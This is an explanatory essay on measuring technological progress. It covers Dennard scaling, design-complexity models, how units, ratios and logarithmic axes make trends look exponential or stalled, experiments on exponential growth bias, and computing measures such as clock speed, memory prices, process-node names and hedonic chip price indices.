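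For about three decades, shrinking transistors brought a further advantage that engineers call Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink to 0.7 of their previous values. The transistor takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and its switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors, each running 40 percent faster, can then fit in the same area without producing more heat.

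Dennard scaling helps explain why chips became denser, faster and more economical at the same time. But it stopped working in the mid-2000s and applies only to one family of transistors, so it can't explain a gap that had already existed for a century. Brooks's argument also covers the earlier relays and vacuum tubes. They too only had to distinguish one state from another, so engineers could replace a moving metal arm with a stream of electrons. The same freedom helps with transporting information, since a telegraph message doesn't need to deliver any particular amount of energy as long as the receiver can read it.

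### Losses and connected parts

Machines that process energy also lose some of it, which the second law of thermodynamics makes unavoidable. A message, by contrast, can travel without any loss of information, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s. The best steam engines converted less than 1 percent of their fuel's energy into work in 1700 and about 40 percent in 2000. That is more than five doublings in three centuries, but efficiency can't exceed 100 percent, so there is room for only about one more.

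Koh and Magee think that losses matter mainly because they force engineers to design the parts of a machine together. They don't think this ceiling explains energy technology's slower progress, because rising efficiency was an extra source of progress that information technology did not have.

The idea comes from Daniel Whitney, a colleague of theirs at MIT. To transfer as much power as possible between two components, an engineer has to match their impedances (roughly, how strongly each opposes the flow of power), so changing one means redesigning the other. Logic circuits use so little power that designers can ignore the mismatch and treat the parts as separate modules. High power also produces side effects that engineers must control, such as waste heat. High-power machines often need components that do several jobs, because separate ones would make the machines too large or heavy. A team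 can therefore improve one module of a chip without waiting for the others, while changing part of an engine can lead to a long round of redesign.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this effect mathematically. In the model, a technology consists of components, each with a cost, and changing one component affects d components, including itself. At each step, an inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for the d components it affects, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

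In the simplest case there is one component, with a cost c between 0 and 1, and every new cost in that range is equally likely. The chance that a new design is cheaper is c, and a cheaper design saves c/2 on average. The expected saving from each attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2, so progress slows as the cost falls. After many attempts t, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t. With connected components, the result becomes

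cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and each component affects only itself, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each affects three, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only 21 percent, and halving it takes eight times as many attempts. An improvement has to make several things cheaper on balance, and random changes rarely do.

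The long-run rate of improvement does not depend on the number of components, so a chip with billions of transistors can improve faster than an engine with a few hundred parts if each transistor affects few others. When components differ in how many others they affect, the hardest ones to improve eventually determine how fast the whole technology improves.

This model relates cost to the number of attempts, so it gives exponential growth over time only if the number of attempts also grows exponentially. Basnet and Magee suggest this might happen because they suppose that inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, so a larger stock of ideas produces more new ones. In one of their simulations, each idea takes part in one attempted combination per step, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Since each new idea requires two existing ones, the stock grows by about 12.5 percent per step.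 When Basnet and Magee allowed each basic idea to appear only once in any combination, ten basic ideas yielded at most 1,023 combinations, and growth followed an S-curve. In their model, growth continues only if science supplies new basic ideas often enough.

All technologies draw on the same stock of ideas, but they do not benefit equally. Basnet and Magee's final equation is

rate of improvement = K × A / d

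where K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, d is the number of components that each component affects, and A is the power in the scaling law, ignoring its sign. A is about 3 for chips and at most 1 for combustion engines. Chips improved about seven times as fast as engines, so scaling explains a factor of three or more, and d would have to be about twice as large for engines to explain the rest. That is plausible, but Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two technologies are not a rigorous test of the scaling term and that at least ten would be needed. They also mention a separate study of theirs, based on patents, which they interpret as support for the effect of interactions. (They describe the correlation between d and the rate of improvement as positive, which fits their equation only if they mean 1/d.)

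The evidence from energy technology is mixed. Koh and Magee point out that impedance mismatches are smaller in electrical systems than in mechanical ones. As their explanation predicts, the powered distance of electrical lines grew by 13.2 percent a year, while that of mechanical transmission by ropes, belts and shafts grew by 0.7 percent. But electric motors, which have fewer moving parts than combustion engines, improved by 2.6 percent a year in power per litre and per kilogram, compared with 4.5 to 5.6 percent for engines. Koh and Magee do not rule out other causes, such as differences in demand.

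### A target the industry set for itself

Some writers explain Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In this account, chipmakers believed that the number of components would double on schedule, so they spent whatever was needed to make that happen.

Brooks describes how this worked for memory chips. When the standard chip held about 16,000 bits, every manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect a chip with four times the capacity, and so when to have samples ready. The companies also came to agree on when the schedule should slow down. Computer designers could plan products years ahead because they knew how much memory would fit on a circuit board and how fast the processor would be. SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, also based its planning on Moore's law.

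Koh and Magee accept that expectations may have influenced chipmakers, but they reject self-fulfilling prophecy as a general explanation of exponential progress. Computing power per dollar was already growing exponentially long before Moore's article. Many of the other trends they studied had no such prophecy to drive them. Engineers could hardly have aimed for a powered-distance target when nobody had published a measure of it.

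This reply shows that technologies can grow exponentially without a shared target, but the target may still have mattered for chips. Brooks's account suggests that it made progress more regular, because a company that was late lost customers, while one that was very early gained little if the rest of the computer was not ready. Planning may therefore have made Moore's line straighter, even if it did not cause the growth.

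A target also has to be technically possible to meet. If American carmakers had agreed in 2024 to double fuel economy every two years, the average new car would have to travel about 870 miles on a gallon by 2034. No amount of coordination would achieve that, because a gallon of gasoline contains a fixed amount of energy and a car has to push a certain amount of air out of its way.

### Is exponential growth unique to computing?

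Some computer scientists go further and argue that exponential growth seems to be unique to computing and information technology. Their main argument is that a chip, unlike a car, consists of a huge number of identical parts, and engineers can double that number by making each part smaller. They add that whole computer systems and the number of people using them have grown exponentially too, so the better chips were put to use.

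The argument about identical parts is incomplete because it omits the key point that a transistor still does its job when it is smaller. A large battery also consists of identical cells, but a cell half the size holds about half the energy. The claim itself is wrong if it means that other technologies do not grow exponentially, since Magee and colleagues found good exponential fits in all 28 domains they studied.

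For the slowest technologies, though, a good exponential fit may be weak evidence of exponential growth. Battery storage per dollar rose only about fivefold in 55 years, and over such a small range an exponential curve and a straight line are hard to tell apart. The exponential explained 77 percent of the variation and the line 55 percent, but Koh and Magee warn that the two figures are not strictly comparable. The evidence is much clearer for powered distance, where the exponential explained 93 percent and the line 18 percent.

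Other technologies have also improved quickly, including 3-D printing, MRI and capacitors. The energy that capacitors store per kilogram and per litre grew by 15 to 22 percent a year, although they still held about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. Computing is unusual because it has improved so fast for so long. Calculations per second per dollar grew by about 31 percent a year for 114 years, and no energy measure with a record of a century or more grew half as fast.

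## How can arithmetic and axes make a trend look exponential or flat?

Engineers can usually describe the same progress with several quantities, each with its own growth rate. A chipmaker that learns to make smaller components can report their width, how many fit on a square millimetre, or what each one costs. These numbers all come from one improvement, but they change at different rates, and on some charts the progress seems to have stopped.

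### Powers

Suppose a chipmaker doubles the number of components per square millimetre every two years for 50 years, which is 25 doublings. Brooks calculates that each doubling requires components only 71 percent as wide as before, because they shrink in both directions.

| Quantity | Change after 50 years | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a component | Falls to 1/5,793 | −15.9% | Halves in 4 years |
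| Components per millimetre | Rises 5,793-fold | 18.9% | Doubles in 4 years |
| Components per square millimetre | Rises 33.6 million-fold | 41.4% | Doubles in 2 years |
| Components per cubic millimetre, if their height shrinks too | Rises 194 billion-fold | 68.2% | Doubles in 16 months |

If a quantity q grows exponentially at rate k and doubles in time T, then qⁿ grows at rate nk and doubles in time T/n. Density per square millimetre is the square of density per millimetre, so it doubles in half the time.

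All four rows are correct, but they matter to different people. A company that builds chipmaking equipment has to keep up with the shrinking width, while a customer who wants more memory on a chip benefits from the density per square millimetre. Comparing an area in one technology with a length in another is a mistake. Telescopes, for instance, seem to improve twice as fast when a chart shows the area of their mirrors instead of the diameter, and some charts of particle accelerators plot a quantity that rises with the square of the beam energy.

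But taking a power can't make growth exponential if it wasn't already. The squares of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which grow by a smaller factor at each step. On a logarithmic axis, squaring doubles the steepness of a line but does not straighten a curve.

### Products and ratios

Multiplying two exponentially growing quantities adds their growth rates, and dividing one by the other subtracts them:

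e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)  and  e^(at) / e^(bt) = e^((a−b)t)

The fuel economy and horsepower of new American cars each roughly doubled between 1975 and 2024, so miles per gallon multiplied by horsepower rose about fourfold, doubling every 24 years. The product is a reasonable measure of engineering progress, since designers can trade power for economy or the reverse, but it rose faster than either quantity alone.

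Dividing by a falling quantity also adds to the growth rate. If a computer's performance grows at k = 0.25 while its price and power consumption each fall at 0.10, performance alone doubles every 2.8 years. Performance per dollar grows at 0.35 and doubles every two years, and performance per dollar per watt grows at 0.45 and doubles every 18 months. Dividing by volume and weight as well could make the line even steeper.

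Whether dividing by watts as well as dollars is justified depends on how the buyer pays. Suppose the computer costs $1,000 to buy and $1,000 in electricity over its lifetime. After ten years at these rates, the new model is 12 times as fast, and both costs have fallen to $368. The buyer gets 33 times as much performance for each dollar spent, but performance per dollar per watt has risen 90-fold. The larger figure multiplies two savings that the buyer can only add. Dividing by both would make sense for someone with separate limits on money and electricity, such as a spacecraft designer.

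### Reciprocals

Some measures approach a limit while their reciprocals do not. The table is for a hypothetical machine that reads addresses on letters and whose errors fall by 90% every five years.

| Year | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 letters | Letters per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 99.99% | 1 | 10,000 |

On a chart of accuracy, progress appears to end in year 5 because all later gains fit within one percentage point. A logarithmic axis doesn't help, since 99.9 is less than 1 percent larger than 99. But the number of letters per error doubles every 18 months throughout.

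If a postal service pays a clerk to correct each error, the chart of accuracy shows the benefits fairly. The machine's improvement saves 900 corrections per 10,000 letters over the first five years, 90 over the next five, and 9 over the last five. But if someone needs a long run without mistakes, letters per error is the better measure. Assuming errors are independent, the machine has a 50 percent chance of getting through about 7 letters without an error at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent, and 693 at 99.9 percent.

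The reciprocal of an exponential is also exponential, with the same rate and the opposite sign. For other kinds of growth, the reciprocal can have a different shape. If the machine's error rate fell by two percentage points a year, from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, the number of letters per error would be 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50. The percentage growth rate rises every year, so the line bends upwards on a logarithmic axis and progress looks faster than exponential, even though the error rate falls by the same amount each year.

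### Logarithms and other changes of unit

Some common units are logarithmic. A tenfold increase in sound intensity adds ten decibels, so a loudspeaker whose output doubles every two years gains about three decibels in each two-year period. The same progress is exponential in watts and linear in decibels. Doubling the number of decibels multiplies the intensity by an amount that depends on the starting level, since going from 10 to 20 is a tenfold increase and going from 40 to 80 is a ten-thousandfold one. Similarly, some AI ability scores rise in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete.

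An analyst can make any steadily rising measure exponential by choosing a suitable unit. Let D(q) be the date, in years from some starting point, at which a technology first reached the value q. Then 2^D(q) doubles every year by construction, however fast q rose. The equation that dated jet fighters from their speed, payload and other attributes provides a rough D. Raising 2 to the power of its result would give a measure of fighter quality that doubles about once a year, and using 1.1 instead of 2 would give one that grows by about 10 percent a year.

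Whether it is harmless to replace D(q) with 2^D(q) depends on which of Stevens's types of scale the measure uses. A ranking of cars by comfort is ordinal, so 2^D(q) is as good a unit as D(q), and there is no fact about whether comfort grows exponentially. A count of components is on a ratio scale, so 2^D(q) is a different quantity, and anyone who proposes it has to explain why people should want more of it.

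But the type of scale often doesn't determine which measure to use. Letters per error and errors per letter are both on ratio scales, as are a component's length and area. Choosing between such measures requires a purpose, such as estimating a postal service's costs.

### Totals and records

Totals can grow exponentially without the technology improving. If a country's population grows by 1 percent a year and spending on batteries per person grows by 6 percent a year, the storage capacity sold each year doubles about every ten years, even if every battery is identical and the price never changes. Someone planning an electricity grid needs to know that total, but it doesn't measure whether batteries are getting better.

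In Koh and Magee's data on power lines, powered distance grew much faster than powered distance per dollar. If the same lines set both records, spending per line must have grown by about 8.5 percent a year, which would account for two thirds of the growth in powered distance.

Records can also rise without any improvement, because more attempts produce more lucky results. Suppose that light bulbs last 1,000 hours on average, with lifetimes following a bell curve and a standard deviation of 100 hours. The longest-lived of ten bulbs lasts about 1,154 hours on average, the longest-lived of 100 about 1,251, and the longest-lived of 1,000 about 1,324. Each tenfold increase in testing adds less than the one before, so luck of this kind cannot produce decades of doubling. Luck could do so if results were far more uneven. For example, if the number of results that reach a given level falls to a quarter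 each time that level doubles, then four times as many attempts double the expected record, and exponential growth in attempts makes the record grow exponentially too.

Records show what is technically possible, but averages are better for showing what people have. The two measures can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. If the best machine doubles in speed every two years and people typically use machines that were the best six years ago, their machines are an eighth as fast as the current best.

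### How people extend an exponential trend

Even with a suitable measure, people are poor at judging where exponential growth will lead. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski imagines a drop of water in London's Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. It fills the stadium in 46 minutes, but after 39 minutes the stadium is still less than 1 percent full.

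In classic experiments from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described the answers well. If a series grows as e^(bx), people extend it as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb) instead of e^b. With perfect intuition, α and β would both be 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph.

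*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of how large the resulting error is. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975, so b is 1 and the index multiplies by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, it should reach 22,026 by 1980. With α = 1, the model predicts that a typical person will guess about 400 from the numbers and 180 from a graph. Adding the last year's increase of 93 every year until 1980 would give 613. The value of α varied between people, and an α of 1.1 would raise the number-based guess to about 650, which is still far too low.

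People in these experiments seem to underestimate the growth factor rather than forget to keep applying it, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. This follow-up also found that showing people a longer stretch of the series did not help.

Taking reciprocals did help. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested replacing population density with square miles per person, or rising prices with the litres of gasoline a dollar buys, so that growth appears as decline. They gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 exponentially falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Among the students who had to predict a value for 1980, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter made essentially correct predictions. Part of the gain may come from the task rather than from a better sense of growth, because the answer to a falling series must lie between the last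 number and zero. A second experiment avoided this problem by showing 27 students pairs of curves on graphs and asking which would reach the edge of the chart first. In each pair, one curve steepened like exponential growth and the other flattened like exponential decline. The two always reached the edge together, but the students chose the flattening curve 67 percent of the time.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested the bias on a real process, the spread of COVID-19, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In March 2020, they asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. People also tend not to notice such errors.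 In the experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants greatly overestimated their accuracy despite a financial incentive to answer well.

How an analyst states a growth rate can change people's estimates of growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a scenario in which 974 cases grow by 26 percent a day to about a million in 30 days, or by 9 percent a day to about 13,000. Some participants received these percentages and others received the equivalent doubling times, about three and eight days. In a review of the experiments, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) report that using doubling times significantly reduces exponential growth bias.

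### Reading a logarithmic chart

A logarithmic axis should make extrapolation easier, because people extend straight lines well. But it also makes amounts harder to read, and experiments on the two effects seemed at first to contradict each other.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 Americans a chart of total US deaths from COVID-19 up to 18 April 2020. About half saw an ordinary axis and the rest saw a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to their summary of the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 84 percent answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 41 percent with the logarithmic one. For a similar question about an invented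 disease, their regression implies that 92 percent answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 10 percent with the logarithmic one. Guessing would have produced more than 10 percent, so most people probably read the logarithmic axis as if it were an ordinary one.

The ordinary axis suits these questions better because they are about how many people died, and a logarithmic axis shows multiples. A reader objected that the logarithmic chart might suit other questions better, and Romano and colleagues agreed that they could not rule this out.

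Participants also predicted what the total would be a week later. The average guess was 71,250 with the logarithmic axis and 63,429 with the ordinary one, and the actual number was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high, whereas people usually guess too low, so this is weak evidence about how people extend exponential growth.

The effects on attitudes are less certain than the paper's title suggests. Without statistical controls, the two groups barely differed in their support for closing businesses, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. Differences appeared only after Romano and colleagues controlled for factors such as worry and understanding of the chart, which the type of axis could itself have changed. They also cite a Canadian study that found no effect of the axis. But *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) found that people who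 saw logarithmic charts made less accurate predictions, considered COVID-19 less dangerous and gave less support to measures against it. Most predictions were too low on both types of axis.

Other experiments found that logarithmic axes improve predictions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) explained logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of invented epidemics, and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31 percent a day, their estimates were close to correct on a logarithmic axis and too low on an ordinary one. For the fastest epidemics, estimates were clearly worse on the ordinary axis only when it extended to 10,000 cases, which squashed the early growth along the bottom. In an experiment with 521 people, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that people extended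 straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, and that a logarithmic axis reduced the error.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the tasks were different. They showed 95 Lithuanian students graphs of the same invented epidemics in three countries, drawn on one axis or the other, and asked them both kinds of question.

| Task | Correct on ordinary axis | Correct on logarithmic axis |
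|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which of two countries a third will follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, students had to read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. The correct value was about 300, but many answered 500. When students had to predict a number of cases, they underestimated it on the ordinary axis and overestimated it on the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic axis helped them recognise the pattern more than it helped them calculate.

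Half the students were studying computer science and half foreign languages, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. A short lesson on how to read the charts then reduced errors on both axes, and the computer science students improved more.

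## Why does computing look exponential on some measures and stalled on others?

In 1981, the processor in the first IBM PC ran at about 5 megahertz, or 5 million clock cycles a second. By 2000, processors ran at about 2 gigahertz, 400 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.2 years. At that rate, a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,000 gigahertz. Instead, clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s at about 3.5 gigahertz, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling.

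The two measures diverged when Dennard scaling failed. Smaller transistors could still switch faster, but the chip could no longer get rid of the heat. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) gives average figures for 177 Intel desktop processors, grouped by launch year.

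| Average for new models | 2000–2004 | 2005–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (gigahertz) | 2.38 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Cores | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Nominal feature size (nanometres) | 141 | 61 | 29 |
| Launch price | $511 | $415 | $210 |

Features shrank to a fifth of their earlier width, so about 24 times as many fit in the same area. Clock speed rose by 27 percent. Performance on the SPEC benchmarks grew faster than clock speed, but its growth slowed from 60 percent a year in the 1990s to 41 percent from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2013. The doubling time for performance lengthened from 18 months to two years and then to 2.7 years.

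The last of these rates comes from a version of the benchmark that runs several copies of a task at once, so it gives full credit for extra cores. A single program may gain much less. If a fraction p of its work has to happen in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

When p is 10 percent, 16 cores run the program 6.4 times as fast as one core, and 32 cores run it 7.8 times as fast. Even if the number of cores kept doubling, the program's speed would level off at no more than ten times that of one core. Work that splits into many independent pieces, such as searching a large collection of documents, doesn't have this problem.

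### Memory and disks

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, compares several measures of computing and finds four different patterns in what a dollar bought. They made the comparison because Muehlhauser kept meeting people who thought every measure always grew exponentially.

| Quantity per dollar | Trend up to 2014 |
|---|---|
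| Computations | Still growing exponentially |
| DRAM (a computer's main working memory) | Almost exactly exponential for many years, then slower |
| SRAM (faster memory, used close to the processor) | Very fast growth from 1980 to 1990, slower afterwards |
| Hard disk storage | Exponential for about 30 years, then roughly flat after 2011 |

DRAM chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote these figures from a standard textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson.

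The decline in memory prices slowed before the growth in chip capacity did. Tuomi cites an index by the economist Bruce Grimm in which memory chip prices fell by 41 percent a year in the late 1970s, 37 percent in the early 1980s and about 19 percent from 1986 to 1996. At those rates, the time it took prices to halve rose from 16 months to more than three years, while chip capacity was still doubling every 18 months.

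A shortage can make bytes per dollar stall or fall even though no disk or chip has become worse. Hard disks stalled on this measure after floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011 and prices rose. Some companies that had set their prices on the assumption that storage would keep getting cheaper struggled to provide their services. DRAM prices also rose steeply in late 2025, when demand from AI data centres exceeded supply.

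### Kurzweil and Tuomi

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." Clock speed was already a counterexample. The book included a projection of clock speeds up to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, but actual speeds fell far short of it.

Kurzweil knew that clock speeds had stalled, and he usually emphasised price-performance. This is reasonable, since few buyers care how a processor achieves its results. But Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the data behind a later version of his curve, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. They extended Koh and Magee's series instead, and the extended series supported his claims about computations per dollar.

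Tuomi argued in 2002 that none of the popular versions of Moore's law fitted the evidence. Kurzweil replied that, if Tuomi was right, two of his own computers could not have existed. The first, which he used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and executed a quarter of a million instructions per second. The second, which he had bought recently for $2,000, executed a billion per second.

If the first machine cost $3 million and he bought the second in about 2003, price-performance rose 6 million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 19 months on average. But two points can't show whether growth was steady, because an exponential curve passes through any two positive values. Tuomi did not deny that computers had improved enormously, or claim that they had improved linearly. Muehlhauser and Rieber conclude that Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant percentage rate, while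 Kurzweil used it very loosely.

Tuomi fitted separate trends to successive groups of Intel processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Yet from 1971 to 2000 the count rose from 2,250 to 42 million, doubling about every two years. The long-run rate is faster than most of the separate trends because much of the growth came in jumps between groups.

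Some of these jumps came from a change in what a processor chip contained. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a few months later a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were cache, a fast memory that Intel had previously put on separate chips or left out. Transistors fit more densely in memory than in logic, so putting cache on the processor chip raised the count quickly.

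A forecaster looking 30 years ahead would have done well with Kurzweil's loose sense of "exponential". The strict sense matters more to someone planning five years ahead, because a count that doubles every 24 months grows 5.7-fold in that time, while one that doubles every 54 months grows only 2.2-fold.

Tuomi's case is weaker on prices, partly because of an arithmetic error. He cites estimates that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. He converts the last figure to a halving time of 24 months, but a price that falls by 41 percent a year halves in about 16 months. The corrected halving times for the two earlier periods are 42 and 20 months. On these estimates, prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the popular claim of halving every 18 months. The decline still wasn't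 strictly exponential, because the annual rate more than doubled between the first period and the last. Tuomi also cites the economist Ariel Pakes, who estimated a fall of only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000.

Tuomi also points out that chart-makers have considerable freedom in how they date a chip. They could place 16-kilobit DRAM chips at 1976, when the chips were available, or at about 1983, based on the number shipped. Being able to move points by up to seven years makes it much easier to find a straight line.

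### Energy per computation

People who run computers on batteries or pay for their electricity care about how many computations they get from each joule of energy. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that this number had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law. When Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, efficiency rises 83-fold at the earlier rate and 14-fold at the later one. The end of Dennard scaling, which stalled clock speed, also contributed to this slowdown.

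These figures describe computers working at full output, but most computers are idle much of the time. Koomey expected that reductions in idle power could keep the slowdown from showing up in typical electricity use for a decade or more. Individual product lines can also improve faster than the average. The chipmaker AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years.

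Erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so energy per computation cannot keep falling forever. Today's chips use several orders of magnitude more than this minimum. At the slower rate of improvement, they would take several more decades to reach it.

### What "2 nm" measures

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length. For a long time, that length had a stable relationship to the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that turns the current on and off. The names fell from 1.5 micrometres in 1982 to 90 nanometres in 2002, and transistors shrank accordingly.

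The names of chip generations stopped corresponding to a transistor length when manufacturers changed the transistor's shape. From 2012 they turned the channel that carries the current on its side, so it stood up from the silicon like a fin, and no single length described the transistor any more. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* describes the names since then as entirely a marketing device.

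The essay instead measures the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is the minimum distance between neighbouring gates multiplied by that between neighbouring metal wires. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. The fin-shaped transistors prolonged the trend for about another decade. By the "2 nm" generation, shrinkage had clearly slowed.

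A reader who took the process names "5 nm" and "2 nm" as actual lengths and widths would wrongly conclude that the newer process fits 6.25 times as many transistors into the same area. The numbers in the names have kept falling at a regular pace partly because manufacturers can choose the next one without measuring anything.

Smaller transistors are also not necessarily cheaper. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, separates the two effects with a simple identity:

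cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new process about every three years. Each one halved the area per transistor, and the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. If that cost had stayed constant, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 21 percent a year. With the two-year interval that began in the mid-1990s, it would have fallen by 29 percent a year.

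Both assumptions later became less accurate. According to Intel's published figures, the area per transistor fell by an average of only 38 percent per generation between its 130 nm and 22 nm processes, because the wiring took up more room. Manufacturers had previously offset rising costs by switching to larger wafers, but the planned switch to 450-millimetre wafers never happened. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014, and its next generation took nearly five years. Halving the area every five years at constant processing cost would lower the cost per transistor by only 13 percent a year.

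### The chip price puzzle

If chips were improving more slowly, their prices should have fallen more slowly too. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) producer price index, which tracks what manufacturers charge, microprocessor prices fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues noticed that this slowdown did not fit the evidence that performance was still rising and the launch prices of new chips were falling.

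They traced the problem to the index's matched-model method, which compares the price of each model with the price of the same model in the previous period. Suppose a manufacturer sells a processor for $300. A year later, it launches one twice as fast at the same price. If it cuts the price of the old model to $150 to keep it competitive, the index correctly records a 50 percent fall. If it leaves the old model at $300, the index records no change. The new model has no earlier price for comparison, so its better value never enters the index. If the manufacturer did this every year, the index would stay flat while the price of a given amount of performance halved annually.

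Intel's price lists changed in this way. Every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 had its list price cut within a year. The same was true of about 60 percent of the models launched from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that did not appear on the lists. Outsiders can't tell which, because Intel doesn't publish the prices customers actually pay.

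Byrne and colleagues therefore built a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and so can compare a new model with an old one. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient d gives the change in price for a fixed level of performance. For 2010 and 2011 it was −1.03, so prices fell to e^(−1.03), or 36 percent, of their previous level. Byrne and colleagues preferred to use only prices from each model's first year on sale, before unlisted discounts were likely to distort them.

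| Average price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All four measures agree for the early 2000s and then diverge. The bottom row shows an index in which Byrne and colleagues replaced the benchmark score with characteristics such as clock speed, cache size and number of cores. Like the official index, it fell more slowly after 2004, and from 2004 to 2009 it fell even more slowly than the official index did. Byrne and colleagues argue that clock speed dominated their index, so when clock speed stalled, the equation showed chips hardly improving.

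Flamm disagrees with Byrne and colleagues. Using detailed chip characteristics with Intel's list prices and with retail prices, he found that price declines had slowed markedly, as they had for memory chips and chips made to order. He thinks their preferred index most likely shows a steady decline because it leaves out other characteristics that affect price. In his view, even a perfect measure of performance would not be enough, because some features change what a chip costs to make. He also found that the effect of each characteristic on performance varied greatly between benchmarks, so a single average score may not represent what buyers want.

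Some of Byrne and colleagues' results support his caution. The benchmark score explained about 45 percent of the variation in prices, while the technical characteristics explained more than 70 percent. The average fall of 42 percent a year after 2009 also depends heavily on 2011, when prices fell by 64 percent. The average for the other three years is about 32 percent.

The choice of chips could also affect the results. Only 53 percent of Intel's models had SPEC scores, and their average launch price fell by 59 percent between the first and last periods, compared with 14 percent for models without scores. To check for bias, Byrne and colleagues compared matched-model indices for the two groups and found them similar. But this check is weak for the later years, because they argue that matched-model indices no longer worked by then.

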